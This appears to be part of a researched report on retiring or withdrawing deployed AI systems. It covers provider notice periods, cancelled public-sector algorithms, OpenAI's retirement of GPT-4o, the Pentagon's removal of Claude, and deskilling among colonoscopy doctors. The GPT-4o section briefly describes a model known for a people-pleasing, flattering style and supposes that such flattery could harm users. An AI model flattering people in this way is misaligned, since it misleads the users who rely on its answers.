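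Providers keep changing their own interfaces. The Decoder's *Google makes Interactions API the default interface for Gemini models and agents* reports that Google has made a new interface the default for its models and will add agent features only to it. When Google updated a preview version of its Antigravity agent in September 2026, it renamed several built-in tools and shut down the old version 18 days later.

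### Retirement notices

The office's replacement took about 21 weeks, counting two months' notice plus twelve weeks. The table compares that with the notice providers give before retiring a model.

| Provider and case | Notice | Weeks short |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's stated minimum for generally available models; AWS's usual period | 6 months | None |
| OpenAI, GPT-4.1 | 3 months | 8 |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.5 | 60 days | 12 |
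| AWS, for some models | 45 days | 14 |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29 days | 17 |
| Google, Gemini 4 Argon | 14 days | 19 |

OpenAI gave half the notice for GPT-4.1 that its policy seems to promise. Gemini 4 Argon had been generally available for only seven weeks when Google announced its retirement on 1 December 2026, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which copies Google's announcements.

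An office that moves to the same provider's newer model does not have to choose a supplier. With marked claims ready, it might finish in a few weeks, as Tursio did, in which case sixty days would be enough. Microsoft sets most models' retirement dates at launch, 18 months ahead, but normally names the official replacement only 90 to 120 days before the old model retires. Its government customers typically get a 30-day overlap between versions.

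Providers also differ in what happens on the day a model is retired. Requests to the retired model fail at Anthropic and under AWS's *Model lifecycle* policy. Google now sends many such requests to a newer model, and Microsoft upgrades many customers automatically unless they opt out. Rerouting avoids a backlog, but the office would be sorting claims with a model it might never have tested. If it has clerks or a second model ready, a failure is safer because everybody notices it.

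That assumes the program reports the failure. Kim found a dog-breed identification program that answered "Golden Retriever" every time after its model became unavailable. If the claims program turned every error into "ask for more papers", the office would write to 4,000 people a week asking for documents that many had already sent.

Kim estimates that 82% of the moves away from retired models came after the shutdown date, with a median delay of 39 days. Late moves made up 89% of the total for Anthropic's models, which mostly had 60 to 114 days' notice, and 13% for an OpenAI service with a year's notice. Longer notice seems to help, though 97% of moves from one OpenAI preview model came late despite six months' warning. These figures come from public code on GitHub, which includes many projects that nobody depends on, and 45% of the genuine late changes looked like planned work with no sign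 of a breakdown. A public office would probably do better, but the figures give little reason to rely on notice alone.

Only 8% of the developers who named their new model had moved to another provider. Retiring a model forces every customer to change something, so it ought to be a rival's best chance to win them over, but most still took their old provider's next model.

The office buys its model through a cloud provider, so the provider's retirement dates may apply instead of the developer's. The office may also be able to pay for more time, because AWS lets customers keep using some older models for a while at a price the developer sets. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that price was $6 per million input tokens (tokens are short pieces of text), according to Barking Iguana, a technical blog. At roughly 12,500 tokens a claim, the office's 4,000 claims a week would cost about $300, far less than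 a backlog would.

### Open-weight models

If the office has a model on its own disk, nobody else can retire it. The office can run the model on its own machines or on machines rented from any suitable host, and its prompts and fine-tuning carry over because the model stays the same. It should still rerun its marked claims after a move, since hosts may compress a model or use different settings. Casey and colleagues chose an open-weight model, Qwen3-32B, as their main replacement. It was the cheapest finalist and the only one available in all their regions.

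An office that uses an open-weight model now gives up fairly little capability. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka estimated that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed ones. The best American one was about six months behind, which matters to an office whose rules exclude Chinese models. For sorting claims into three piles, either gap probably matters less than how well the model reads halting English. The office would also have to pay for machines and for people to run them securely, and the model's faults would remain as long as it was not updated.

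Open weights make it easier for the office to leave its supplier, but they also make it harder for an authority to withdraw the model from everyone, because the developer can't switch off the copies or list who has them.

How much this matters depends on who holds the copies. A regulator can find a benefits office and order it to stop, whichever kind of model it uses, but it can't do the same with an anonymous user who downloaded the file to write fraudulent claims.

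Hosted models could give customers some of the same security while still allowing a recall. Anthropic keeps the weights of its retired models and hopes to make those models publicly available again one day. If a provider kept serving an old version to customers who had already tested it, those customers could replace it at their own pace, and a single order could still end supply everywhere. Anthropic retires models to free computing capacity for new ones, so customers who stayed on an old version would probably have to pay for the machines it runs on.

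## What happened when deployed AI systems were withdrawn?

Governments and companies have already withdrawn many AI systems, so some of the reasoning about the benefits office can be checked against real cases. For the best-known cases, outsiders can find out who ordered the withdrawal, how much notice people had, what replaced the system and whether the decision was later reversed, but costs are much harder to find.

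### Public bodies that dropped an algorithm

The British research group Data Justice Lab made an early collection of such cases, *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022). It lists 61 automated decision systems that public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused or cancelled. The researchers gathered the cases mostly in 2020, by asking experts and searching news reports and official documents, so the systems are older than today's language models. The list includes facial recognition for the police, scores for a child's risk of abuse, and programs that searched benefit records for fraud.

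Public bodies had put 31 of the 61 systems into use before stopping. They dropped another 12 during development or after a trial. In the other 18 cases a ban or moratorium came first, though some police forces may already have tried the technology. The researchers counted the reasons for each decision and found more than two per system on average:

| Reason | Systems |
|---|---|
| Officials doubted that the system worked | 31 |
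| Civil society groups criticised it or protested | 26 |
| Journalists investigated it | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Officials worried about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| A government review criticised it | 12 |
| Politicians intervened | 8 |
| Problems with procurement or ownership | 6 |
| The supplier stopped offering it | 3 |
| Other | 5 |

These public bodies cancelled AI systems mainly because the systems did not work or people objected to them, whereas cloud customers considering leaving a provider talk mostly about cost and effort. Outside pressure mattered most once a system was in use. Critical media coverage contributed to 17 of the 31 cancellations after use, and an official review or legal challenge contributed to 18.

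That pressure could take years to work. Australian officials used a system called "robodebt" to match records automatically and demand repayment from people who seemed to have been overpaid benefits. Thousands of them owed nothing, but had to prove it. The government kept the system for nearly four years despite official reviews, press coverage and legal challenges. In the claims sorter example, the value of an exit depended on somebody noticing the harm in time, but in Australia the officials who could have stopped the system did not act even though plenty of people had noticed.

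In *The Fall of an Algorithm*, Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024) studied 40 algorithms that critics wanted abandoned, 24 of which had been abandoned by the time they wrote. Most of the organisations that gave up an algorithm did so voluntarily, and the cases that needed a court took much longer. Arkansas used an algorithm to decide how many hours of home care people received under Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. One recipient whose hours fell asked the state to turn it off and go back to human assessors, which took three years and a court ruling. In a similar case in Idaho, the recipients' lawyers worked 2,000 hours and spent more than $40,000 on experts to win a settlement.

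When courts ruled against algorithms of this kind, officials scrambled to set up a new process, for example by training people to assess applicants. A cloud customer can usually keep the old service running until the new one works, but these officials lost the algorithm at once and no longer had the process it had replaced. Johnson and colleagues found that stand-alone products such as chatbots were much easier to drop than algorithms inside bureaucratic decisions, because other procedures had come to depend on those algorithms. Collingridge would have called this dependence entrenchment. Johnson and colleagues advise organisations to plan and budget for a back-up.

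Dropping an algorithm rarely undid its past decisions. In most cases, employers did not reconsider rejected job applications, and officials did not reopen closed child welfare investigations. British exam boards, however, did reverse their decisions. After protests over grades that an algorithm had adjusted, they replaced them all with teachers' assessments, which they could do because teachers had already assessed every pupil. The benefits office has no such record for the claims its model missorted, so clerks would have to read them again. Arkansas paid $460,000 to three people whose care it had cut, but hundreds of others in the same position received nothing.

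A product can also stay in use after one customer drops it. Palo Alto ended its contract with PredPol, a company that sold crime predictions to the police, but PredPol still had contracts with dozens of American cities, many of which it had not disclosed. A month after the Los Angeles police stopped using its software, the company changed its name to Geolitica.

*AI Debris* (2026) is named for what remains after an organisation switches a system off, such as biased decisions and procedures that still depend on it. The paper proposes a list of actions to take and evidence to keep when decommissioning a system. It also warns of "paper compliance", where an organisation has the right documents but lacks the capacity or clear responsibility to act on them. A benefits office in that position would have an exit plan but be unable to carry it out.

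All these collections consist mostly of failures that became public. In *To Build or Not to Build?*, Chappidi and Singh (2026) searched a database of 2,109 AI incidents and controversies and found 91 in which an organisation had abandoned a system. Of the 91 cases, 77 concerned a system already in use, and 81 involved ethical concerns such as bias or surveillance. A lack of money, staff or computing power played a part in only four.

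Chappidi and Singh surveyed 28 people who work on AI systems. The respondents described 12 abandoned projects, nine of which had ended before deployment. They most often blamed difficulties in development, followed by a lack of resources. The only project that ended at the deployment stage was a chatbot for people applying for public assistance.

The survey is small and its respondents volunteered, so its proportions mean little. But an office that quietly cancelled an AI subscription and went back to its old spreadsheet would never appear in an incident database, so the published cases probably make withdrawal look more contentious than it usually is. They also leave out systems that organisations kept but should have withdrawn. Respondents described five projects that they thought their organisations should have abandoned.

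### OpenAI's two attempts to retire GPT-4o

Public bodies usually gave up a system under pressure from its critics, but OpenAI tried to remove a model that many of its users liked. When it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it took the older GPT-4o out of its chatbot, ChatGPT. It reversed the decision within 24 hours because so many paying customers asked for the old model, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) adds that only paying subscribers got it back, and that some users had grown attached to the model, which was known for its people-pleasing style.

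By the measures that the cloud inquiries used, the change put almost no burden on most of these users. They had no programs to rewrite and no data to move, and they could talk to the new model in the same window, but they still objected. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some subscribers had wanted more time to move work such as creative brainstorming, and had preferred GPT-4o's warmth, a reason that does not arise when a customer moves a database.

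On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, and this time it did not reverse the decision. Two weeks was short notice, but users had in effect already had six months to get used to the newer models. OpenAI had also responded to their complaints by adding controls for warmth and enthusiasm to those models. It reported that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

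The 0.1% figure probably understates how many people cared about GPT-4o. If OpenAI counted everyone who used ChatGPT, most of them could not have chosen GPT-4o, because OpenAI had restored it only for subscribers. If 5% of users were paying, the 0.1% would be 2% of subscribers. For every 100 million users, that would be 100,000 people, not counting any who had already left.

Organisations got better terms than individual subscribers. Developers could still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's API after it left ChatGPT. OpenAI retired its GPT-5 models from ChatGPT on the same day, but Enterprise customers could keep them for six more days, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Enterprise and education customers can also turn on some older models for a limited transition period, according to OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*. These arrangements help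 with unfinished projects and workflows that depend on a particular model, but they offered less to subscribers who simply liked talking to GPT-4o.

Johnson and colleagues found that organisations abandoned consumer products faster than systems that governments used on people who might not even know about them. Users' protests reversed the withdrawal of GPT-4o just as quickly. Subscribers got the model back in a day, while it took three years to get the Arkansas algorithm turned off. The subscribers could cancel their payments, but the Medicaid recipients affected by the algorithm had no other state programme to turn to.

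OpenAI controlled every copy of GPT-4o in ChatGPT, so it had the technical power to withdraw the model, but its first withdrawal lasted only about a day. When it finally retired the model, it gave low use as the reason. A provider might one day have to withdraw a model because it harms people by flattering them, and those users might be the first to demand its return.

### The Pentagon's removal of Claude

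In 2026 the American military had to stop using Claude, Anthropic's family of models, on orders from its own leadership. The Pentagon had used the models for research and intelligence analysis. They also ran inside Maven Smart System, a data platform that the contractor Palantir operates for the military.

Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and for "mass surveillance of Americans". The Pentagon wanted contracts that allowed any lawful use. The table gives the main events of 2026. The events up to March come from the appeals court's opinion, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

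| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January | Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, directs the department to put "any lawful use" into AI contracts |
| 24 February | Hegseth gives Anthropic until 27 February to accept |
| 26 February | Anthropic refuses |
| 3 March | Hegseth formally determines that Claude is a significant supply chain risk |
| 6 March | The department orders the removal of Anthropic's products as soon as practical, and within 180 days at most |
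| 27 August | A federal judge in California rules against the government |
| 25 September | A federal appeals court in Washington rules for the government |
| 5 October | The BBC reports that the Pentagon has stopped using Claude |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case |

The government's position is that the military must be able to use its software for every lawful purpose, without a supplier's restrictions. Two of the three appeals judges accepted that Claude posed a security risk under a 2018 law on government purchasing. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing tasks the department considered authorised (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

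Anthropic holds that it should be able to refuse uses it considers dangerous without the government treating it as a security threat. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even when there is no evidence of hostility. It also argues that Hegseth skipped the notice and the chance to respond that Congress required. He made his determination the day before Anthropic received the notice by email.

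The California case concerned a parallel designation under a different law. Kelley (2026) reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* that Judge Rita Lin found the designation was "unlawful retaliation" and Anthropic's products were no meaningful threat to national security. Lin permanently blocked the measures Anthropic had challenged, including an order to federal agencies to cut ties with the company and a ban on unrelated business between Anthropic and military contractors. But the Pentagon could still stop buying Claude and choose another supplier, according to Popular AI (2026) in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*. Neither court therefore required the military to keep using it.

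The 180 days ran out on 2 September. The Air Force Research Laboratory had told its contractors to remove every Anthropic product a day earlier, by 1 September, according to TechNews' *封殺速度加快，美空軍內部下令全面移除 Anthropic 期限比五角大廈還早* (2026), a Taiwanese report on an internal memo. On 10 September, Under Secretary Emil Michael estimated that about 90% of the classified work had moved. He told Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, that Palantir's part had moved months earlier. The removal ran late because Claude was part of several systems, according to 정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, a Korean report that draws on the BBC's.

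The BBC's report came seven months after the March order. Seven months is also the longest transition a cloud provider can propose under the EU's Data Act. That is fairly quick for a large organisation with many connected systems. The financial institution that gave evidence to Britain's competition regulator expected a change of cloud to take a year. But the Pentagon had advantages that few deployers share. OpenAI, Google and xAI had capable models ready and wanted the work, and the department had the authority to make its contractors cooperate.

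Those in charge of the move say it went well. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said the replacement had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Michael said Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster. Both have reasons to play down problems, since Michael was defending the department's decision and Sankar's company works for the department. There seem to be no public test results comparing the old and new systems on the same tasks, and no public figure for the cost.

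An anonymous official told Vincent that Claude on a home computer could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. The official blamed the limits of the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform, which could not run agents or read an inbox. Those limits would have affected any model, so the comparison is not evidence against the replacement.

Michael also thought the Pentagon was wrong to rely on a single model, regardless of Anthropic's terms, because the supplier could have fallen behind its rivals for any number of reasons. The department now uses several models. If it had done so in January, the March order would have caused less disruption, whichever side was right about the contract.

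The lawsuit is still open. On 20 November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case, since it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Even if Anthropic wins completely, the Pentagon might not return to Claude. The withdrawal has become harder to reverse because the Pentagon has connected its systems to other models and trained people on them. Returning would require a second migration, and no court has ruled that the Pentagon must buy from Anthropic.

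The cloud inquiries examined why customers stayed with providers they could keep using as long as they liked. ChatGPT's subscribers in August 2025 and the users of Maven did not choose to leave. OpenAI decided for the subscribers, and Hegseth decided for the Maven users. A deployer in that position may lose a system it has no complaint about without having planned for the loss.

### Doctors without their AI

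The Pentagon replaced one model with others, but an organisation that wants to go back to people needs to know whether they can still do the work. The best-known evidence comes from Polish doctors who perform colonoscopies, examining the bowel with a camera and removing adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined records from four centres that had introduced AI colonoscopy software in late 2021 as part of a trial. The software was then on for some days and off for others. The study compared examinations from the three months before the software arrived with examinations from the three months after, leaving out the first 100 at each centre, when doctors were still getting used to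 it. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had been in practice for 27.6 years on average.

| Examinations | Number | Share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma or cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After, on days without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| After, on days with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

On days without AI, the detection rate was six percentage points lower than before the doctors started using AI (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5 points). The difference remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex. If the doctors' use of AI caused the whole drop, about 60 fewer of every 1,000 patients they examined without it would learn that they had a growth.

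Romańczyk told Fortune (2025) that the result was a surprise. The researchers suspect that doctors came to rely on the software and paid less attention without it. Some experiments fit this explanation. In one cited by Budzyń and colleagues, people reading breast scans detected fewer cancers when they expected help from a computer. Fortune notes similar worries in aviation, where professionals have sometimes relied on automation at the expense of safety.

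Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, warned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) against concluding that AI alone caused the fall. Workload is an obvious alternative explanation. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, or from about 42 to 73 per doctor, not counting the 100 that the researchers excluded at each centre. Hurried doctors may find fewer growths, and the researchers had no data on how long the examinations took.

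With AI, the Polish doctors' detection rate was 25.3%, no better than before the software arrived. An analysis of 20 earlier trials found that AI increased detection by about eight points, so they might have been expected to reach about 36%. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the earlier trials exaggerated the benefit of AI because the doctors working without it had already lost some of their skill. But something that lowered detection for everybody that winter, such as the extra patients, would produce the same pattern.

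The other evidence is mixed. Detection fell at all four centres, but mostly at the two that started with the highest rates, and unusually high rates tend to fall back towards the average anyway. The average number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) found per examination hardly changed. On the other hand, more of the patients in the second period were men, who have more adenomas, so detection should have risen slightly.

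The study supports a warning about deskilling more than an estimate of its size. Budzyń and colleagues ask for randomised crossover trials, in which the same doctors would work with and without AI in a random order. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviewed the findings for American gastroenterologists a month after publication, and a letter, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues, 2025), followed in the same journal in December. Neither adds new patient data, so they can't settle whether AI caused the fall.

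Whether the doctors lost attention or skill matters for reversibility. A lapse of attention seems more likely, since three months is a short time for someone with 27 years of practice to forget how to recognise a growth. Attention might return within days if the software were permanently removed, while skill would need retraining. The study can't show which they lost, because the doctors kept switching between days with AI and days without it. Younger doctors who trained with the software might be worse off, since they would have no earlier skill to recover.

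Cloud customers also have to retrain their engineers when they switch suppliers, but in the new supplier's tools. When an organization goes back from AI to people, its staff may have become worse at the work itself. Suppose that after two years of checking the model's piles, the benefits office's five remaining clerks each sort 30 claims a day instead of 40, and put 8% of claims in the wrong pile instead of 5%.

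The five would then clear 750 claims a week instead of 1,000, and the backlog would grow by 3,250 a week instead of 3,000. That difference is small because most of the backlog comes from the loss of the other 15 clerks. The effect on accuracy would be more serious. The five would missort 60 of the 750 claims, compared with 50 of the 1,000 they used to handle, and the office might not notice because it has stopped measuring how well people sort claims. If it hired 15 new clerks to clear the backlog, they would have to learn the job from five people who were out of practice.
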